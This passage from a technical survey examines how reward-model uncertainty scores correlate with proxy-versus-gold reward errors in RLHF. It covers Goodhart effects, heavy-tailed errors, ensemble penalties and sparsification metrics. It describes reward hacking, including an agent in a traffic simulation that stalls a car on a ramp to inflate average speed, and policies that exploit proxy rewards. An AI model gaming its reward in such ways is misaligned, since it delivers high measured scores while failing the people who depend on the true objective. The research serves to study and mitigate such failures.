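The negative coefficient for the small ensemble means that its members tended to disagree less as the difference between the proxy and gold rewards grew. Zhang and colleagues think models with 3 billion parameters don't capture the preferences well enough. Using five small models instead of three didn't produce a consistent upward trend on TL;DR either, and they suggest that the models' size may matter more than their number.

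However, another of their experiments suggests that size is not the whole explanation. They repeated the setup with a 3-billion-parameter policy and proxy and the same gold model, and the last-layer width again rose with the difference between the proxy and gold rewards on both datasets. A last-layer score from a network of this size can therefore follow the average error, even though the spread of three such networks did not follow the 7-billion-parameter proxy's error.

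Another possible reason is that the small ensemble measured uncertainty about a different model from the one whose error was measured. The policy trained against the 7-billion-parameter proxy, and the difference in rewards appears to be that proxy's error. The small models came from OpenLLaMA, a separate reproduction of LLaMA, and may not have shared the proxy's weaknesses. Suppose the proxy gave an overoptimized summary a reward of 4, while the three small models gave it 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and the gold reward was 1. The proxy's error would be large, but the ensemble's spread would be tiny because all three small models were close to the gold reward. If the policy produced more such summaries as training went on, the correlation could turn negative.

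The published coefficients can't confirm this explanation, but it would fit the better result of the larger ensemble, whose members started from the same pretrained model as the proxy. One could test it by measuring the distance between the proxy's reward and the small ensemble's mean reward, which is 3 in the example.

### Two proxies and a 70-billion-parameter gold model

Bukharin and colleagues used a newer and larger gold model, Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, to relabel the comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset of human preferences. They then trained two proxy reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with different random seeds for the order of the data, and standardized the rewards.

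Pearson's correlation between uncertainty and gold reward was −0.05 on responses from the starting policy and −0.70 on responses optimized for disagreement between the two proxies. The first proxy gave similar rewards to both sets, so no one could have told from its rewards alone which set was worse. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that high uncertainty is a useful sign of low quality, but that uncertainty does little to separate good from bad among ordinary responses.

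Neither coefficient measures how uncertainty correlates with the gap between proxy and gold reward, and −0.05 is compatible with almost any such correlation. If uncertain responses are as good on average as others, and the proxy overrates them as often as it underrates them, an uncertainty score can predict the size of the proxy's errors perfectly and still have no correlation with the gold reward.

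For the optimized responses, the correlation of −0.70 between uncertainty and the gold reward gives a rough estimate of the correlation between uncertainty and the first proxy's overestimate. If the proxy's reward is unrelated to both uncertainty and the gold reward, that correlation is 0.70 when the proxy's reward hardly varies and 0.49 when it varies as much as the gold reward (calculated here). The overestimate and the gap should be nearly the same for these responses, since the proxy overrates almost all of them.

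The −0.70 is also hard to interpret because, by the paper's notation at this point, the score is the weighted difference of the two proxies' rewards, R₁ − λR₂, rather than their spread. If λ is as large here as elsewhere in the paper, the −0.70 may arise mainly because the second proxy, like the gold model, gives the worst responses low rewards.

For ordinary responses, a large λ is hard to reconcile with the coefficient of −0.05. If each proxy had a correlation of 0.5 with the gold reward and 0.8 with the other proxy, λ = 10 would give −0.49 (calculated here). The proxies would have to be almost useless to give −0.05, yet a policy trained against them improved for about 50 steps. With λ = 1 or the plain spread, one would expect a value near zero. Bukharin and colleagues may therefore have used a different λ or the spread for this analysis.

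If they used the spread, the estimate was very noisy, because with two members the logarithm of the spread contains as much random variation as the logarithm of the gap. At s = 0.5, the correlation between the logarithms is 0.41 when σ is known exactly, but only 0.17 with an ideal two-member ensemble (calculated here). A low coefficient from two proxies on ordinary responses would therefore be weak evidence of how well a larger ensemble could perform.

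It is also uncertain how far the −0.70 correlation applies to ordinary overoptimization. The responses optimized for disagreement met the paper's stricter criterion for a successful attack, which requires a very low gold reward, on 93% of training prompts and all test prompts. Bukharin and colleagues also trained a policy against the proxy for three times the number of steps that gave the best performance, and its responses met the criterion on only 1 to 3% of prompts. They often found these responses good apart from minor quirks such as excessive formatting. Optimizing for disagreement also misses responses that both proxies overrate, a limitation Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge, so the −0.70 describes errors that the two proxies don't share.

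### Studies without a coefficient for the gap

A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that reports Spearman's ρ or Kendall's τ between a reward model's uncertainty and its error against a gold reward. Sun and colleagues ran tests with reversed labels and unfamiliar domains but didn't measure the error of individual rewards. Singha assumes the relation between uncertainty and error instead of measuring it.

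In 2024, Yang and colleagues had gold rewards for a large set of responses, but used them to judge the responses that best-of-n selects under an uncertainty penalty. They also observed that the penalty grew with heavier optimization and took this as a sign that the uncertainty estimates work as intended. Like the rising curves in the PPO experiment, this is an average over many prompts. The average uncertainty of the selected responses could rise even if uncertainty is not highest where the proxy is most wrong.

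*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), a paper on language bias in AI evaluators, reports rank correlations between uncertainty and reward, but this analysis has no gold reward. It measures uncertainty by the average negative log-likelihood, which is higher for text to which a model assigns lower probability, and correlates this with the average reward across languages. Over 16 combinations of reward model and task category, ρ averages 0.381 and ranges from −0.660 to 0.862. A positive value means that languages with higher uncertainty tend to receive higher rewards. If the responses were equally good in all languages, these differences in reward would be errors, and ρ would measure how uncertainty relates to the average overestimate per language, but checking whether they were equally good would require a gold reward.

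In the same data, rank and Pearson correlations can differ widely. For the reward model URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, the chat category has a ρ of 0.120 but a Pearson correlation of 0.522. A few languages with extreme values could cause such a difference. The coefficients from the PPO experiment and from Bukharin and colleagues are all Pearson correlations, so the rank correlations for those experiments might be quite different.

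### The coefficients side by side

| Study and uncertainty score | Correlated with | Responses | Coefficient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving: variance of 3 to 42 members' probabilities | KL divergence from the oracle's probabilities | Existing pairs of Reddit summaries | Spearman | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Zhang and colleagues: last-layer width | Difference between gold and proxy reward | PPO samples, probably averaged by step | Pearson | 0.98 (HH), 0.99 (TL;DR) |
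| Zhang and colleagues: spread of three 7B models | Same | Same | Pearson | 0.98 (HH), 0.91 (TL;DR) |
| Zhang and colleagues: spread of three 3B models | Same | Same | Pearson | 0.79 (HH), −0.59 (TL;DR) |
| Bukharin and colleagues: weighted difference of two rewards, by the paper's notation | Gold reward | Samples from the starting policy | Pearson | −0.05 |
| Bukharin and colleagues: same score | Gold reward | Responses optimized for disagreement | Pearson | −0.70 |

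The weak coefficients come from responses that had not been optimized against the reward model being tested, and the strong ones from responses that had. This pattern appears across models and tasks, but the studies differ in so many other ways that the whole difference can't be attributed to the choice of responses. The uncertainty score also matters, since the spread of three models had a correlation of 0.91 or −0.59 on the same TL;DR run, depending on which models were in the ensemble.

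Zhang and colleagues and Bukharin and colleagues also chose gold models related to their proxies, which may have concealed errors that the gold model and proxy share. None of the coefficients in the table is a rank correlation between uncertainty and the gap between proxy and gold reward on single responses. Gleave and Irving come closest, but they measure error as a divergence between probabilities on pairs. A rank correlation on single responses could be computed from the logs of the PPO experiment, which contain the proxy reward, gold reward and uncertainty for the responses from every tenth step. Computing ρ separately for each of these steps would show whether the last-layer width can identify the overrated responses in a batch or only tracks the average error over the run.

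## Extreme samples, mixed samples and selection for high proxy reward

The rank correlation between an uncertainty score and error depends heavily on which responses are in the sample. The same score can have a correlation near zero on one set of responses and 0.75 on another, without being any better at telling similar responses apart. A small group of unusual responses can account for most of the correlation. In other cases, such a group can contain the errors that matter most for optimization but hardly change the correlation.

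### A group that is high on both variables

Suppose a share p of the responses is garbled. Every garbled response has a higher uncertainty and a larger gap than every normal one, but uncertainty and gap are unrelated among the garbled responses and among the normal ones. In a large sample,

ρ = 3p(1 − p) and τ = 2p(1 − p).

The formula for τ comes from counting pairs. Pairs with one garbled and one normal response are always concordant and make up 2p(1 − p) of all pairs. The other pairs are as often discordant as concordant, so they cancel out. For ρ, dividing the ranks by N makes them run from 0 to 1. The average rank is then 1 − p/2 for garbled responses and (1 − p)/2 for normal ones, a difference of 1/2 for any p. The covariance between the two sets of ranks is therefore p(1 − p)/4, and dividing this by 1/12, the variance of evenly spaced ranks, gives 3p(1 − p).

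| Share of garbled responses | ρ | τ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The score is equally good in all three rows. It separates garbled text from normal text, which may be useful, but gives no other information. Two studies of the same reward model could therefore report 0.27 and 0.75 only because one included more garbled responses. Bukharin and colleagues report coefficients of −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on optimized ones, and pooling the two sets would have produced a different coefficient.

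Pearson's correlation also depends on how far the group is from the other responses. If 1% of the responses are 20 within-group standard deviations above the rest on both variables, Pearson's correlation is 0.0099 × 20² / (1 + 0.0099 × 20²) = 0.80, while ρ is still 0.03. A large difference between the two coefficients is a good reason to look at the scatter plot.

Another check is to leave out the most uncertain responses and recompute the coefficient. When 10% of the responses are garbled, removing them lowers ρ from 0.27 to 0. Some decline is normal even for a perfect score, because the removal narrows the range of σ. If log σ is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, leaving out the top 10% lowers the correlation of the logarithms from 0.41 to 0.36 (calculated here). A drop to nearly zero suggests that one group produced the whole coefficient.

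Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, observed this kind of inflation in real data, although the correlation was between GPT-5's scores as a judge and reference labels for the same responses, rather than between uncertainty and error. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. With four serious candidates per prompt, the Pearson correlation was 0.47. Adding one deliberately unhelpful response per prompt raised it to 0.82, although the judge was no better at distinguishing the serious candidates.

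### Missing the worst one percent

The opposite problem is a high coefficient that hides a serious failure. Suppose the uncertainty score orders 99% of the responses perfectly by gap, but gives the 1% with the largest gaps the lowest uncertainties of all. Ensemble members that all overrate the same feature could produce this pattern. If the score also orders the gaps correctly within that 1%, then for a share p of such responses

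ρ = 1 − 6p(1 − p) and τ = 1 − 4p(1 − p).

With p = 0.01, ρ is 0.94 and τ is 0.96. Most readers would take these values as evidence of an excellent score.

The failure is serious for best-of-n if the large gaps are overestimates, but fairly harmless if they are underestimates, because best-of-n would rarely choose those responses anyway. Suppose each response independently has a 1% chance of being in the missed group. A draw of 100 responses then contains at least one from that group with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If its reward is overestimated, its proxy reward is likely to be among the highest, so best-of-n will often choose it. A penalty on uncertainty makes that choice even more likely, because it lowers the rewards of the competing responses by more.

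Heavier optimization makes even rarer failures matter. In their largest runs, Coste and colleagues drew 12,500 responses per prompt. If one response in 10,000 belonged to the missed group, 71% of sets that size would contain at least one such response, while ρ would be 0.9994 (calculated here). A test on a few thousand responses could not reliably distinguish this value from 1.

These probabilities assume that the missed responses are spread evenly over prompts. If they all came from 1% of the prompts, best-of-100 sampling would draw them only on those prompts, and ρ over the whole sample would be the same. It therefore helps to check the uncertainty and prompt of each of the responses with the largest overestimates.

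### Easy and hard prompts

Prompts can form groups in the same way as garbled and normal responses. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard. Every response to a hard prompt has a higher uncertainty and a larger gap than any response to an easy prompt, but uncertainty and gap are unrelated among the responses to any one prompt. The pooled correlation, computed over all responses, is then ρ = 0.75. This doesn't help best-of-n, which only chooses between responses to the same prompt, where the correlation is zero.

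Pooling can also hide a strong correlation within prompts. Suppose uncertainty orders the gaps perfectly within every prompt, but the hard prompts have larger gaps and lower uncertainties than the easy ones. The formulas for the missed 1% apply again with p = 0.5, giving pooled coefficients of ρ = −0.5 and τ = 0, although the within-prompt correlation is 1.

In Landesberg's main benchmark of 5,000 prompts with four candidates each, the pooled correlation between the judge's scores and the labels fell from 0.47 to 0.27 when each prompt's average was subtracted from both. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the scores and 81% in the labels. Differences within prompts therefore contributed only √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27, or about 0.06, to the pooled 0.47 (calculated here). Choosing the response with the highest score achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would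 have made over random choice.

The pattern was similar for five other judges tested on 500 prompts, with pooled correlations from 0.31 to 0.87 and within-prompt correlations from 0.23 to 0.70. A pilot came closer to ordinary best-of-n by drawing all four responses from the same model. The pooled correlation was 0.70, but the judge picked the best response only 27.4% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. The pilot had only 24 prompts, so these numbers are very uncertain. All these results concern how well scores measure quality, and the difference between pooled and within-prompt correlations could be larger or smaller for uncertainty and the gap. But the cause of this difference applies to any two variables that both vary between prompts.

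The direct remedy is to compute Kendall's τ-b separately for each prompt and average the results, as Landesberg does for the judge's scores. A single prompt with four responses gives a very noisy estimate, since τ has a standard deviation of 0.49 when the variables are unrelated. Averaging over 1,000 prompts reduces the standard error to about 0.016 (calculated here).

A within-prompt coefficient needs to be judged against a ceiling calculated within prompts. If log σ has a standard deviation of 0.5 over all responses, but 80% of its variance lies between prompts, its standard deviation within prompts is only 0.22. For a perfect score, the correlation of the logarithms then falls from 0.41 in the pooled sample to 0.20 within prompts, and an ideal ensemble of five members reaches only 0.10 (calculated here). A within-prompt coefficient of 0.10 may therefore look like a failure even though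 it is about the highest a five-member ensemble could achieve.

The pooled coefficient is the better measure for decisions between prompts, such as which answers to send to a human reviewer, because these decisions don't require uncertainty to rank the responses to a single prompt. Landesberg tested a similar use, choosing which prompts to send for a reference label based on uncertainty. The width of a confidence interval, or the disagreement between repeated judgements, had a correlation of about 0.26 with the benefit of getting the label, and using it to choose prompts captured 26% of the benefit of the best possible allocation.

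### Early and late training steps

Mixing training steps can have the same effect as mixing prompts. If half the responses come from early in a run and half from late, and every late response has higher uncertainty and a larger gap than every early one, the pooled ρ is again 0.75, even if uncertainty and gap are unrelated at every step.

A gradual drift in both batch averages is enough to raise the correlation over all single responses. This correlation was only 0.20 in the earlier example of batch averages that rise together during training. It is 0.57 if both averages rise steadily by a total of 4 within-step standard deviations, and 0.75 if they rise by 6 (calculated here). Longer training can therefore raise the coefficient just by letting both averages drift further.

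Computing the rank correlation at a fixed training step removes the drift. Repeating this at several steps, which the logs of Zhang and colleagues' PPO runs would allow, shows whether the uncertainty score becomes less useful as the policy changes. Removing differences between prompts as well requires several responses to each prompt from the same version of the policy. Sampling five completions per prompt at intervals during training, as Eisenstein and colleagues did, would provide these.

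### Selection makes errors one-sided

An optimizer doesn't sample responses at random, since it looks for high proxy rewards, and this changes the errors it encounters. Let the gold reward be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the proxy add an independent normal error with mean 0 and variance σ². Among responses with proxy reward r, the expected overestimate is

r · σ² / (1 + σ²).

This is the part of the proxy reward that remains after subtracting the expected gold reward, for which Gao and colleagues give the formula. At a proxy reward of 2, the results are:

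| σ | Expected overestimate | Expected gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The errors average zero over all responses, but they are mostly positive where the proxy reward is high, and more so where σ is large. Selecting for high proxy reward therefore changes the correlation between uncertainty and overestimate. If two randomly chosen responses have σ = 0.5 and σ = 2, the more uncertain one has the larger overestimate half the time, because its error is as likely to be negative as positive. If both have a proxy reward of 2, this rises to 88% (calculated here). The same uncertainty score can look useless for predicting overestimates in an unselected sample and very good among responses with high proxy rewards.

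For best-of-n, it makes sense to compute the coefficient among the top few percent of responses by proxy reward, but selecting them also changes which values of σ occur. If half of all responses have σ = 0.5 and half have σ = 2, then 99.9% of the top 1% have σ = 2 (calculated here). Because σ hardly varies among these responses, even a perfect score has a correlation near zero. In this example, the score is most useful for comparing the top responses with others, which a coefficient restricted to the top doesn't measure. Comparing responses with similar, fairly high proxy rewards is more informative if the sample is large enough. With only 20 responses, ρ has a standard error of about 0.23 when the variables are unrelated.

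Differences in σ can even make the gold reward fall, which independent normal noise with the same σ for every response can't do. Suppose half of the responses have σ = 0.5 and half have σ = 4, and that σ is unrelated to the gold reward:

| Proxy reward | Share of responses with σ = 4 | Expected gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 0.59 |
| 2 | 54% | 0.79 |
| 3 | 88% | 0.43 |
| 4 | 99% | 0.26 |

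At a proxy reward of 2, nearly half the responses have small errors, and these are mostly good. At 4, almost all responses have large errors, and their gold rewards are close to average. The expected gold reward eventually rises again, reaching 0.47 at a proxy reward of 8 (calculated here). Unequal error spread alone can therefore make the expected gold reward fall over some range of proxy rewards, even when errors average zero for every type of response and every gold reward. Errors on unfamiliar responses may still be the main cause of the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

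### Heavy tails

In the previous example, large errors were still normally distributed, so extreme ones were very rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examine what happens when extreme errors are more common. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

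Kwa and colleagues consider all responses with a proxy reward above a threshold t and let t grow. If the error is independent of the gold reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the gold reward, the average gold reward of these responses approaches the average over all responses. The benefit of selection disappears because a very high proxy reward almost always comes from an extreme error. If the error is independent of the gold reward but has a light enough tail, and the gold reward has no upper limit, the average gold reward of the selected responses grows without limit.

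A KL penalty doesn't prevent the failure when the tails are heavy. Suppose a policy assigns a total probability of c/t to responses with a proxy reward above t. This raises the average proxy reward by at least about c and requires a KL divergence of at most about (c/t) · log(1/P), where P is the probability of such a response under the starting policy. With a heavy tail, log(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases. The policy can therefore reach a much higher average proxy reward while staying almost the same as the starting policy.

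Current reward models may not have this problem. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They also used the larger model to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The rewards looked approximately normally distributed, except that the larger model's results for random tokens were ambiguous. A search for sequences with extreme rewards found none high enough to cause the failure. These tests measured proxy rewards, so they are only indirect evidence about the errors, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences.

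If errors are light-tailed, something other than heavy tails must explain why the gold reward falls in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think that the errors depend on the gold reward, because they proved that independent, light-tailed errors lead to high gold rewards. But their theorem applies only in the limit of extreme selection. In the example with σ = 0.5 and σ = 4, the errors are independent and light-tailed, yet the gold reward falls by two thirds before it recovers. Dependence between error and gold reward is therefore a plausible explanation, but not the only one.

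### Errors that depend on the gold reward

Kwa and colleagues give an example to show that selecting for high proxy reward can be unsafe even when the error averages zero at every gold reward. The gold reward V is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The error X is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 if V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. They state that the average gold reward among samples with proxy reward X + V above a threshold t goes to 0 as t rises. When recalculated, this limit appears to be 1.

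A response can exceed a high threshold t in two ways. It can have a gold reward V above t and no error, with probability roughly e^(−t²/2), or it can have V between −1 and 1 and an error of at least t − V, with probability roughly e^(−t²/8). For large t, the first probability is negligible compared with the second, so almost all selected responses have V between −1 and 1. Within this range, a response with a higher V needs a smaller error to reach t. The probability of a large enough error is roughly proportional to e^(−(t − V)²/8), which contains the factor e^(tV/4). As t grows, this factor concentrates the selected responses near V = 1, so their average gold reward approaches 1. It is about 0.77 at t = 20 and 0.96 at t = 100.

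The argument holds whether the limit is 0 or the corrected value of 1. In both cases the gold reward stays bounded while the proxy reward grows indefinitely, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every gold reward. A perfect uncertainty score would help here by separating the responses with σ = 2 from those with no error.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) describes a case that is harder to detect. The error has the same mean and variance at every gold reward, but its tail is heavier where the gold reward is lower, so extreme errors are more common there. Selecting for the highest proxy rewards then makes the average gold reward fall without limit. An uncertainty score equal to the standard deviation would be the same for every response, so it couldn't reveal this danger. Its correlation with the gap would be undefined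 or, with a little noise in the score, near zero.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also show that an overall correlation between proxy and gold reward can be a poor guide to the best-scoring responses. For a uniformly distributed gold reward and errors that follow a power law, their rule of thumb is that selection may become counterproductive when the selected share is below √(1/r² − 1), where r is Pearson's correlation over all responses. With r = 0.99, this threshold is about 14%. To select the top 1% safely, r would have to be about 0.99995.

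Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend this analysis to errors that depend on the gold reward. If gold reward and error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, the average gold reward of samples whose proxy reward exceeds a high threshold m is approximately m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). The covariance between proxy and gold reward is also a + c, so if the two are positively correlated, the average gold reward keeps rising as selection gets stronger. A gold reward that rises first and falls later therefore requires nonlinear dependence or non-normal errors.

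In another of their examples, the gold reward can't be negative, and responses with low gold rewards are more likely to have very large errors. The average gold reward then falls to zero as selection becomes stronger. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the errors have a lighter, though still heavy, tail, because an error of a given extreme size is then stronger evidence of a low gold reward.

### Reward hacking despite a positive correlation

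Experiments have shown that a positive correlation between proxy and true reward doesn't prevent reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high proxy reward at the expense of the true one. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on traffic control, pandemic response, blood glucose control and an Atari game, using nine proxy rewards. For five of the nine, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable.

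In one traffic simulation, the true reward depended on commute times, but the proxy measured average speed. A small network learned to merge its car onto a highway. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, so the many cars already on the highway didn't have to slow down. This raised the average speed, but the stopped car never finished its commute.

Pan and colleagues then computed Pearson's correlation between proxy and true reward separately over 30 runs of a policy from the first 1% of training and 30 runs of the policy with the highest proxy reward. In most cases the correlation was clearly positive. It was lower for the policy with the highest proxy reward but still high, even where reward hacking had occurred. The correlation did have some predictive value, since there was no reward hacking with the most highly correlated pairs and the most with the only negatively correlated one,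 speed and commute time in the merging simulation.

Proxy and true reward can be positively correlated across runs of one policy even when training lowers the true reward. Light traffic, for example, may improve both rewards in some runs of that policy, but training changes the policy, which can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Similarly, a correlation between uncertainty and the reward gap measured on the starting policy's responses may not hold for the optimized policy, which may produce errors that hardly occur in that sample.

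*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward function that correlates positively with the true reward under a base policy. It defines reward hacking as optimizing that proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. In four realistic settings, including a language model trained on human preferences, the correlation broke down under optimization. This is a stronger result than that of Pan and colleagues, who found a lower but still high correlation. The difference may come from the unit of measurement, because Laidlaw and colleagues compare individual states and actions instead of complete runs.

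They also prove that limiting how far the policy moves from the base policy can guarantee an improvement, if one measures the distance by the χ² divergence. This is the average squared relative change in the probability of each outcome. The reasoning is easiest to follow for single responses. Standardize both rewards under the base policy and write the true reward as r times the proxy reward plus a remainder, which has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, optimization can lower the average remainder by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²). Therefore

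gain in true reward ≥ r · (gain in proxy reward) − √((1 − r²) · χ²).

For best-of-n, χ² equals n²/(2n − 1) − 1. If proxy rewards are normal, this bound guarantees an improvement for best-of-4 only when r is at least 0.74, and for best-of-100 only when r is at least 0.94 (calculated here). Best-of-n may still work well at lower correlations, but the correlation alone no longer guarantees it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) starts from the same uncertainty about the true reward and trains a policy against a set of possible reward functions sufficiently correlated with it, rather than a single proxy.

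## From ranking errors to correcting rewards: measures to report with the coefficient

A rank correlation depends only on the order of the uncertainties, but a penalty subtracts their values. Suppose best-of-n has to choose between two responses:

| Response | Proxy reward | Uncertainty | Gold reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| B | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.6 |

Without a penalty, best-of-n picks B. Subtracting the uncertainty leaves 1.5 for A and 1.0 for B, so best-of-n picks A, which has the higher gold reward. Dividing every uncertainty by four before subtracting leaves 1.875 for A and 2.5 for B, so best-of-n picks B again. Both versions of the uncertainty have the same ρ and τ with error, in this pair and in any larger sample.

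If the penalty is λ times the uncertainty, A beats B only when λ is above 0.67. A very large λ is also harmful. If we add a dull but predictable response C, with a proxy reward of 0.5, an uncertainty of 0.1 and a gold reward of 0.6, C wins once λ exceeds 3.75. The uncertainties rank the three gaps perfectly, but the penalty selects the best response only if λ is between 0.67 and 3.75. If the penalty uses the variance instead of the standard deviation, the range is 0.27 to 6.25 (calculated here).

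The ideal correction would subtract the expected overestimate, which is rσ²/(1 + σ²) at a proxy reward of r, by the earlier formula for normal rewards and errors. This is 0.4 for A and 2.4 for B. The correction therefore depends on the proxy reward as well as the uncertainty. A variance penalty would need λ = 1.6 for A and λ = 0.6 for B to subtract these amounts, so no single λ corrects both exactly.

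### Ensemble penalties and the gold rewards they achieved

In 2023, Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the rewards R₁, …, R_k of an ensemble into one:

| Rule | Reward used for optimization |
|---|---|
| Mean | R̄ = (1/k) Σ Rᵢ |
| Worst case | the lowest Rᵢ |
| Uncertainty-weighted | R̄ − λ · (1/k) Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)² |

The worst-case rule has no λ to tune, but ensemble size has a similar effect. The lowest of five independent normal rewards is on average 1.16 standard deviations below their mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below (calculated here).

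The main experiments used five proxies with 44 million parameters each, which differed only in their random seeds. Under best-of-n with correct labels, all three rules ended with gold rewards up to about 30% above the average for single proxies. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the improvement was up to about 75%. These percentages depend on the zero point of the gold scale, so the order of the methods is more informative. Averaging explains much of the gain, since the mean rule also improved on single proxies. With flipped labels, however, the gold reward eventually declined with the mean rule but not with the other two.

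PPO was harder to control. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules reduced the decline in gold reward, but stopping it also required a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2, which considerably lowered the gold reward it reached.

These results support penalizing disagreement, at least for small proxies and noisy labels. They provide less evidence about how well the spread ranks errors. An ensemble can beat a single proxy because its mean is more accurate, so measuring the effect of the uncertainty score requires a comparison with the mean of the same ensemble.

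### A formula for λ

Coste and colleagues tuned λ and found that 0.5 worked best for best-of-n, though many other values also did well. In June 2026, Hahami and colleagues derived a value instead. They treat the reward of a response as random, with distribution p, and imagine an adversary who replaces p with a less favourable distribution Q. The adversary pays for moving away from p, so the reward to optimize is the minimum over Q of

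E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p).

This minimum equals −β log E_p[e^(−r/β)]. If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², it becomes

μ − σ²/(2β),

which is the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 1/(2β). As β grows, the result approaches the mean rule. As β approaches zero, it approaches the lowest reward in the ensemble.

For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's β equal to the weight of the KL penalty on the policy, though they acknowledge that the two can differ. If the adversary's coefficient is instead cβ, then λ = 1/(2cβ), and someone has to choose c instead of λ. With c = 1 and the KL weight of 0.01 from the PPO experiments, λ is 50, a hundred times the value that worked best for best-of-n. At that value, the variance penalty would select C in the example above (calculated here).

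The formula also needs calibrated variances, so σ² has to match the actual squared errors on average. Dividing all uncertainties by four makes the penalty 16 times smaller. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a tuned λ may have compensated for miscalibrated ensembles, which a λ fixed by theory can't do. But a constant factor can't correct an ensemble whose members share a large error on some responses and none on others, because their spread is too small by a different factor on each kind of response.

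Assuming a normal distribution can give badly wrong results when β is small. Suppose eight of an ensemble's ten members score a response 3 and the other two score it −1. With β = 0.1, the exact expression gives −0.84, but the normal formula gives −10.6, far below the lowest score in the ensemble (calculated here). Hahami and colleagues illustrate the same problem, but still recommend the normal formula for small ensembles because these have too few members to estimate the shape of a distribution reliably.

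Their paper also shows that uncertainty alone doesn't imply a penalty. A Bayesian derivation without an adversary gives μ + σ²/(2β), which adds a bonus for uncertain responses of the same size as the penalty. The penalty's minus sign comes from the decision to guard against reward hacking.

### Giving uncertain rewards less weight

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UARM, a method that reduces the influence of uncertain rewards instead of subtracting a penalty. UARM builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to a prompt and standardizes their rewards within the group. In the paper's example, a good response gets a reward of 8.0 and a verbose one gets a spurious 20.0. The group mean is 9.0, so standardization gives the good response −0.15 and the verbose one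 +1.66, and training makes the verbose one more likely.

UARM multiplies each standardized reward by S/(S + Vᵢ), where S is the estimated variance of the true rewards in the group and Vᵢ is the noise variance of response i. Very uncertain responses therefore have little effect on training, whether their rewards are high or low.

This method also needs the right scale, and the published formula for Vᵢ seems to give the wrong one. It divides the full width of a prediction interval by the normal quantile z and squares the result. A central interval of a normal distribution has a width of 2zσ, so the formula gives 4σ² instead of σ². If S equals the true noise variance, the weight falls from 1/2 to 1/5 (calculated here, with S held fixed). This mistake would not change the rank correlation between uncertainty and error.

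### The sparsification curve

A sparsification curve shows how the average error changes as one discards the most uncertain responses. Let G be the mean gap of all responses, G_u(α) the mean gap after discarding the most uncertain fraction α, and G_o(α) the mean gap after discarding the same fraction with the largest gaps. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues define the area under the sparsification error curve (AUSE) as

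AUSE = ∫₀¹ [G_u(α) − G_o(α)] / G dα.

It is zero if the uncertainties order the gaps perfectly, and it has no fixed upper limit.

Unlike ρ and τ, AUSE accounts for the size of the gaps. In the earlier example of a score that misses only the worst 1% of responses, ρ was 0.94. If those responses have gaps of 10 and the rest have gaps spread evenly between 0 and 1, AUSE is 0.92, worse than the 0.57 that random scores would get (calculated here). The curve itself also shows the failure, because it rises where it should fall.

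AUSE has a practical limit, as ρ and τ do. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues computed AUSE for the distributions that generated their synthetic data and got 0.59 with constant noise and 0.23 with varying noise. Simulated errors can provide a reference value for AUSE too. AUSE also ignores the scale of the uncertainties and the sign of the errors, so a good value is no evidence that a particular penalty will work.

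### AUSE or Spearman's ρ

Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues recommend replacing ρ with AUSE, partly because of ρ values near zero that look like a computational mistake. Another of their results strengthens this suspicion. On the dataset that mixes two curves, an ensemble predicted the average of the two, so its errors ranged from about 0 to 1. They report an AUSE of 0.007, which is possible only if ranking the predictions by uncertainty gives almost the same order as ranking them by error. But they also report a ρ of −0.04 for the same predictions, and the two values can't both be right.

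Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues also criticize AUSE. On the dataset with a gap in the training data, two models predicted distributions that looked very similar, but one had an AUSE of 0.60 and the other 1.39. They therefore question how stable AUSE is under small changes to a model.

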